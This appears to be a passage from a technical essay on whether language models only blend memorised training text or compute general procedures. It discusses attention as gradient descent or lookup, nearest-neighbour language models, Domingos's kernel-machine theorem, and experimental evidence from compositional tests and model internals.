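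Large models trained on ordinary text may not do the same. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the earlier experiments trained models specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, while language models pick up this ability as a by-product of predicting text. They add that the hand-built matrices have properties that real language models' matrices lack. They compared learning from prompt examples with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The agreement between the two varied with the data set, the model and the number of examples, and they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The paper concludes that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

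*From Words to Numbers* (2024), which tested models such as GPT-4 on regression problems given in the prompt, also describes the question as debated. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, point out that attention reduces to gradient descent only for particular settings of its matrices. They fix the matrices and analyze how closely a linear readout of the attention output can fit its training targets. They call the misfit "interpolation error", a third use of the word. Attention whose weights had no component proportional to the scores could not fit the targets at all. The nearly flat softmax isolates this same component.

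Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of how transformers learn from a prompt. But their experiments show that a model containing only attention heads can do more than blend the examples it has read. It can also extract a rule from them and apply it outside their range.

### Building any function from selected points

Two layers of softmax attention, with linear transformations and no feedforward networks, can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another over a closed and bounded range of inputs. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* proved this in 2025. The proof builds everything from one simple piece, a straight line clipped at both ends. It equals $w\cdot x+t$ while that lies between two numbers $a$ and $b$, and stays at $a$ or $b$ otherwise. A single head can imitate a clipped line as follows:

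1. Divide the range from $a$ to $b$ into $p$ equal intervals, and store the starting point of each as a value. These points are called anchors.
2. Choose the queries and keys so that the score is highest for the anchor closest to $w\cdot x+t$.
3. Make the softmax sharp enough to put nearly all its weight on that anchor.

The head then returns a number within $(b-a)/p$ of the right one, plus a small error from the weight on other anchors. Adding clipped lines produces other shapes. For example, between −1 and 1, the absolute value of $x$ is the sum of $x$ clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and $-x$ clipped to the same range. Sums and combinations of such pieces can approximate any continuous function, as was already known from work on ordinary neural networks.

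Both sides of the dispute can cite this proof. Suppose a head doubles numbers from 0 to 10 using the integers from 0 to 19 as anchors. For a query of 7.3, it returns 15 instead of 14.6. Someone who thinks attention retrieves values will say the head copied the nearest entry, as the crude sine table did, and needs more entries to be more accurate.

The entries of a sine table are specific to sines, but the anchors are evenly spaced numbers that would be the same for any function with outputs in that range. The matrices that produce the scores do the doubling, and the head selects 15 because they have already computed 14.6. The lookup adds only rounding, which makes the result less accurate, and clipping, which is essential because linear operations alone can't produce a bend.

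The theorem is weaker evidence for either side than it sounds, since a nearest-entry table with enough entries can do the same. It also shows only that suitable matrices exist, not that training would find them. Its construction begins by rearranging the input into $p$ columns, which ordinary transformer layers don't do. It covers only a bounded range, so the doubling head would return about 20 for every query above 10.

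### Exact lookups chained into a computer

A transformer can run programs by reading single entries exactly, the opposite extreme from flat weights. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes one built by the company Percepta. Its matrices contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction format into which programmers can translate C code. The model runs a program by writing a record of each step as tokens, which later steps read. It has seven layers of 18 heads, and each head's queries and keys have only two components. Instead of using softmax, each head gives all its weight to the highest score and averages only when there is a tie.

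To read the entry at a given position, the head uses an extra key component that offsets the length of the key, as in the comparison with Gaussian kernel regression. The key for position $j$ is $(2j,-j^2)$ and the query for position $i$ is $(i,1)$, so the score is

$$2ij-j^2=i^2-(i-j)^2,$$

which is highest when $j=i$. For position 3, the scores of positions 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. A softmax could come close to this. With the scores multiplied by 10, the right entry would get more than 99.99% of the weight however long the record grew, because scores fall with the square of the distance. The theorem of Veličković and colleagues about blurring in long texts doesn't apply, since it assumes that keys stay within fixed bounds, and these grow with the position.

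Not every step in this machine is a lookup. The machine also needs running totals, such as the number of items on its stack, where it keeps intermediate results. To add 3 and 5, it puts both numbers on the stack and then replaces them with their sum, so the stack's size changes by +1, +1 and −1. A head with equal keys gives these changes equal weight and averages them to 1/3, and multiplying by the number of steps, 3, gives the total, 1. According to the commentary *Can LLMs be PROVABLE computers?*, attention does the memory access and the model's feedforward layers execute the instructions.

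Percepta reports that its model ran at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. In *llm-as-computer*, oaustegard rebuilt the design to check whether a transformer can run programs this way. In that version too, each instruction fetch and each memory read is an attention head that computes dot products and takes the highest. The developer concluded that it works, in a blog post titled *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* Earlier, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand and ran it in a loop to emulate a simple computer.

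These machines are weak evidence of what training produces because, as Spivack notes in *The Internalization of Computation*, the interpreter was compiled directly into the weights. The Poggio Lab at MIT nevertheless describes transformers in general the same way, with attention as the memory read and the feedforward network as the processor. That division fits Percepta's model better than the small models trained by von Oswald and colleagues, where attention did the regression itself.

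The memory reads in Percepta's machine all pass the identity test, yet the system can run any program that fits in its memory. Ordinary computers also read their memory exactly. Unlike Blockhead's tape, the store in Percepta's machine grows during the run. For example, when the model adds 3 and 5, it writes an 8 that the next instruction reads.

### Keys and values made for the prompt

Percepta's model writes its intermediate results as tokens, so a reader can see that the 8 was not in the program. An ordinary transformer passes its intermediate results from layer to layer as vectors, so the provenance test requires tracing what went into the vectors used to compute each layer's keys and values.

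From the second layer on, a table of value vectors would soon become impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need 2.5 billion entries for the second token of a text and about 10<sup>47</sup> for the tenth. These are upper limits, because a vector that could depend on ten tokens may depend on only one or two. In the two-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer's output for an input token depended almost entirely on that token and the next.

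The regression example shows a stronger kind of dependence. With a step size of 1/10, the value under key 1 in the second layer is 1. If the other example in the prompt paired 2 with 6 instead of 4, the first step would take $w$ to $(1\times2+2\times6)/10=1.4$, and the value under key 1 would become $2-1.4=0.6$, even though the example that pairs 1 with 2 hadn't changed. The 0.6 appears nowhere in the prompt, and a table could hold it in advance only by listing every combination of examples that a user might type. If a sharp head in the second layer then put 99% of its weight on key 1, its output would be very close to 0.6, so it would be looking up a number that the first layer had just calculated.

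## Comparing language models with systems that blend stored text

The 0.6 came from the prompt, through matrices learned in training. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who thinks that a model's weights hold memorised pieces of training text and that the model succeeds only by interpolating between them. One way to test this view is to compare language models with a system that does blend stored text, and whose store and similarity measure anyone can inspect. Researchers built such a system in 2019.

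### A language model with a store of text

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a store to an ordinary transformer with 247 million weights. The result is a nearest-neighbour language model, which works as follows:

1. Run the trained transformer over a collection of text. For each token, save the token itself as the value, and save the vector that the transformer computes from the preceding text as its key.
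2. To continue a new text, compute its vector in the same way and find the 1,024 nearest keys.
3. Weight these neighbours with a softmax over their negative squared distances, and add up the weights of neighbours that have the same next token.
4. Mix the resulting probabilities with the transformer's own.

If $f(x)$ is the vector for the new text $x$, the last two steps are

$$p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=y}e^{-\|k_i-f(x)\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|k_i-f(x)\|^2}},\qquad p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x).$$

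The left-hand formula is Gaussian kernel regression on the nearest records, with words as the stored outputs. Suppose the text is "The capital of Iceland is" and there are three neighbours. Two of them, at squared distances 1 and 2, continue with "Reykjavik". The third, about Norway and at squared distance 3, continues with "Oslo". The store gives "Reykjavik" a probability of 0.91 and "Oslo" 0.09. If the transformer alone gives "Reykjavik" 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.53.

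The system averages probabilities rather than words, so it does not need to find a sentence halfway between two others. On its own, the store can produce only words that followed one of the neighbours. Each word may come from a different passage, however, so it can still produce sentences that nobody has written before, much as the image models of Kamb and Ganguli assemble new pictures from old patches. New text therefore shows that a system is not a literal Blockhead, but a system that only blends stored text can also produce it.

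Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Test | Transformer alone | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, storing the transformer's own training text | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books, storing the transformer's own training text | 11.89 | 10.89 |
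| Wikipedia, trained on 100 million tokens, storing 3 billion | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Books, trained on Wikipedia, storing books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

A transformer trained on all 3 billion Wikipedia tokens reached a perplexity of 15.17, so storing the text worked better than training on it. On the first test, adding a cache of the document being read lowered perplexity to 15.79, a record at the time.

Larger models have gained less from the store. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) repeated the experiment in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The store cut perplexity on Wikipedia text by 8% for Llama-2 and about 4% for Llama-3 and Mistral, compared with 14% in 2019.

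In Khandelwal and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the store helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicates of training sentences. They suggest this is because recognising that two texts have the same continuation is easier than predicting that continuation. For example, an English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" lead to the same words without being able to name any of his books.

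Recognising similar contexts takes a good encoder. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the store of text with a model that matches short sequences of words exactly, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. The successful version took its keys from the transformer's final layer, after all 16 attention layers had processed the text. Like the Blockhead that interpolates, this system does most of its processing before blending. The best mixture on Wikipedia text gave the store only a quarter of the weight.

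### Recall and reasoning

Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether better predictions of text lead to better performance on tasks. They built a general store of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and a mathematics store of 200 million tokens from about 3,900 textbooks. They tested each model alone and with each store, on nine tasks that they thought pattern matching could solve and eleven that they classed as reasoning. Some of the scores for Llama-2, out of 100, were:

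| Task | Alone | General store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.6 | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 79.7 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| Questions answerable from Wikipedia | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| Harder science questions | 41.8 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 30.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 |

Geng and colleagues found that adding a store of text helped on eight of the nine pattern-matching tasks. Not all of this was recall, because the largest gain on film reviews came from the store of mathematics textbooks. In one such case, the retrieved words were positive but their contexts had nothing to do with the review, and Geng and colleagues call the success coincidental.

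On the reasoning tasks, pairing each of the three models with each of the two stores gives 66 comparisons with the model alone. Adding a store lowered the score in 56 of them, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in one. Most of the drops were under one point, and the largest was 3.5. For two of the tasks, Geng and colleagues also fitted the mixture weight $\lambda$ to labelled examples, and the best value was close to zero.

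Blending next words cannot combine separate facts or add up numbers, as two of the system's mistakes illustrate. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia gives the two facts in separate paragraphs. The store supplied actors from *Stargate SG-1*, and the system named the wrong one. Each neighbour adds weight only to the word that came after it, so none adds weight to an answer that can be inferred only by combining two passages. Another question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked for the number of instruments. The neighbours were passages that continued with a number, and the system answered 10. The language model alone answered both questions correctly.

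In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers into the store. The score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 on a multiple-choice science test, but only from 23.6 to 46.4 and from 25.1 to 49.9 on two tests with open answers. A strict lookup table would have answered every question correctly. The mixture also gave weight to neighbours with other continuations and to the transformer's own prediction.

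Geng and colleagues conclude that a store does not make up for poor training data, and they cite two earlier studies, both from 2023, with similar results. Wang and colleagues found that a store helps with only a narrow set of tokens and becomes less reliable as the generated text gets longer. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that searching by similarity often misses the statements an inference needs, and that models struggle to use those statements even when the search finds them.

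This is good evidence that language models do something that blending next words by similarity does not. But a model's weights may blend far more text than 610 million tokens, using a better measure of similarity. Geng and colleagues think it unlikely, though not impossible, that a larger store of text would improve reasoning, and they did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Domingos's theorem

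The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a claim that would support this reply. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), he argued that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". A kernel machine answers a query $x$ with

$$f(x)=b+\sum_n a_n K(x,x_n),$$

where the $x_n$ are the training inputs and each $a_n$ is a fixed number. Unlike the weights in kernel regression, these numbers can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

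Domingos's proof follows the model's answer to $x$ during training. Each small training step changes the weights to reduce the errors on the training examples, which also changes the answer to every other input. The change that example $n$ causes in the answer to $x$ is the product of two quantities. One is the current error on that example. The other measures how far the answers to $x$ and $x_n$ depend on the same weights, and it is the dot product of their gradients, where a gradient lists how much an answer would change if each weight increased slightly. For half the squared error, adding up all the changes gives

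$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)+\frac1N\sum_n\int_0^T\big(y_n-f_t(x_n)\big)\,K_t(x,x_n)\,dt,$$

where $f_t$ is the model at time $t$ of training, $T$ is the end of training, and $K_t(x,x_n)$ is the dot product of the gradients at that time.

As an example, the model $y=wx$ starts at $w=0$ and is trained on the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Its gradient with respect to $w$ at input $x$ is $x$, so the similarity of $x$ and $x_n$ is $x\,x_n$ throughout training. For a query of 10, the integrals give contributions of 4 from the first pair and 16 from the second, which add up to the right answer, 20.

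So the theorem applies to a program that stores one number, 2, and correctly doubles any input, however far it is from the training data. The similarity measure also has little to do with closeness, because the query 1 has a similarity of 2 with the training input 2 but only 1 with the training input 1, which is identical to it.

If training had started at $w=2$, the finished model would be identical, but both pairs would contribute 0 because the model would never have made an error on them. The sum therefore describes how training produced the model, not how the model answers a query. The doubling program doesn't compare a query with either pair, and it no longer has them.

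In larger networks, the similarity measure also changes during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* illustrates this with two classes of points, one on a circle and the other in a disk inside it. At first, a point's 100 nearest neighbours by gradient included points from both classes. By the end of training, most had the same label as the point. The network had learned which points to treat as alike, which was most of what the task required. Passing the rule test with such a measure therefore shows little, as with attention's learned kernel.

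Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find Domingos's version hard to interpret because the numbers $a_n$ depend on the query, whereas an ordinary kernel machine fixes them in advance. They prefer to leave the integral as it stands, which shows that the *rate of change* of the network is exactly a kernel machine at each moment.

The theorem's other weakness, that it assumes infinitely small training steps, seems less serious. A blog post, *gradient descent and kernel machines*, argues that the result holds only if training starts near the solution. But *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version that reproduced the output of a small trained network to within the computer's rounding error. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends the theorem to common training methods, with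 an error proportional to the step size. The sum is also attractive in practice because it splits a prediction into a contribution from each training example, which *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) gives as the motive for the exact version.

Courtois and colleagues also tested whether trained networks find an exact algorithm when one exists. The task was to read a row of 128 zeros and ones and output, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. As with the strings of eight digits, a nearest-neighbour table does badly. They trained networks on 10,000 of the roughly $10^{14}$ possible rows with ten 1s. One network, with a design made for the task, learned the algorithm and had an error of $10^{-7}$ on rows with twenty 1s. It succeeded only when it was larger than the task required, and a slight change to the design stopped it from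 learning. A network with extra layers had an error of about 0.001 on rows with ten 1s and 0.01 on rows with twenty.

A standard image network learned to fill in the outline of a shape almost perfectly, including some tricky shapes it had not seen, but failed on more complicated ones. Courtois and colleagues take the failures to confirm Domingos's reading, that networks only interpolate between known data. The failures suggest that ordinary training rarely finds exact algorithms. The theorem doesn't explain them, because it also applies to the network that Courtois and colleagues trained on a simpler task, which gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible inputs after training on 1,024 examples.

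### Brittleness under rewording

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether large language models succeed only on inputs similar to their training examples. Millière and Buckner collect evidence on both sides. For each result, we can ask whether a system that only blended training examples could have produced it.

The main evidence for the sceptic is that small changes to a problem can make performance collapse. Millière and Buckner cite Zečević and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that models could fail on variations of the question "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" If the question were changed to *two* kilograms of feathers, a blending system would still answer that both weigh the same, because the closest texts in any large collection are copies of the original riddle. The result is several generations of models old, but it is the kind of mistake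 a blending system would make.

Kim and colleagues, as cited by Millière and Buckner, found in 2025 that language models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, which works regardless of what the sentences are about. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this mechanism when a valid conclusion is false in the real world. The model then fails the way a system that blends stored text would, even though such a system lacks this mechanism. People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models and people were biased in the same direction on several reasoning tasks.

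Brittleness therefore shows that a model relies partly on familiar content. It doesn't show that the model has nothing else to rely on.

### New combinations and new structures

In controlled tests, researchers decide what the training data contains, so they know which examples the model could have copied. One example is the models that learned subject–verb agreement only from sentences with the verb next to its subject. For "The keys to the cabinet", a system that matched the last few words would find sentences about a single cabinet and continue with "is". It could choose "are" only if its similarity measure picked out the subject and ignored the noun in between, which would mean the measure contained the grammatical rule. Blending with a simple similarity measure could not have produced the models' result.

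Tests of recombination have given more mixed results. In some, a word that appears only as a subject in training appears as an object in the test. Standard transformers are almost perfect at this. A blending system could also manage it if it treated nouns as interchangeable and copied the rest of the sentence pattern from stored examples. Other tests require sentence structures that never occur in training, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Yao and Koller found in 2022 that transformers failed these almost completely, as we would expect a blending system to do.

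But Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the failures came partly from accidental patterns in the notation the tests used for meanings. When they changed the notation in the training data without changing the meaning, transformers did significantly better. This doesn't settle whether transformers blend stored text, because the new notation also changes which stored examples look alike, so it could help a blending system as well.

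Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated artificial languages, so it had to work out the rules of each new language from a few examples. The model matched human accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Blending stored answers could not have produced this, because the meanings of the words in a new language were not in the training data and had to come from the prompt. However, critics found that the model failed on simple variations, such as instructions with more repetitions than those in its training data. It seems to have learned a procedure that works for new words but only within a familiar range of structures.

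### Evidence from inside the models

The clearest evidence against pure blending comes from experiments that control a model's training and change its internal states. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to read short programs that copy values from one variable to another. If a program sets $a$ to 5, then $b$ to $a$, then $c$ to $b$, the model has to report that $c$ is 5. Millière and Buckner describe how the model first relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content, and later developed a general procedure in which attention heads follow the chain from one variable to the next. The procedure depends on the program's structure but not on the particular names or values.

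Blending the answers to similar training programs could not reliably give the right answer, because programs that differ in only one assignment can have different answers. The model instead retrieves items from the program in the prompt and uses each one to determine what to retrieve next. It resembles Percepta's machine in this respect, except that the model learned its procedure through training.

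A model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello is harder to classify. It formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers changed that representation so that one square held a different piece, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. A system that continued each game by blending the continuations of similar games would have no board to alter, so this counts against the simplest form of blending. Later work found that the model worked out the board with many local rules, some of which conflicted, rather than one consistent algorithm. The rules apply to positions that never occurred in training, but some are probably reliable only in the kinds of position that were common in training.

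The best current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it harder to judge what success on a new problem shows. A problem may be unlike anything in the training text even though each step is familiar. For the question about the musical instruments, the steps are 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 1 = 7 and 7 + 4 = 11, and a system could copy each of these sums from a textbook. It would still have to pick the right numbers out of the question and carry each total into the next sum, which it could not do by copying from the textbook.
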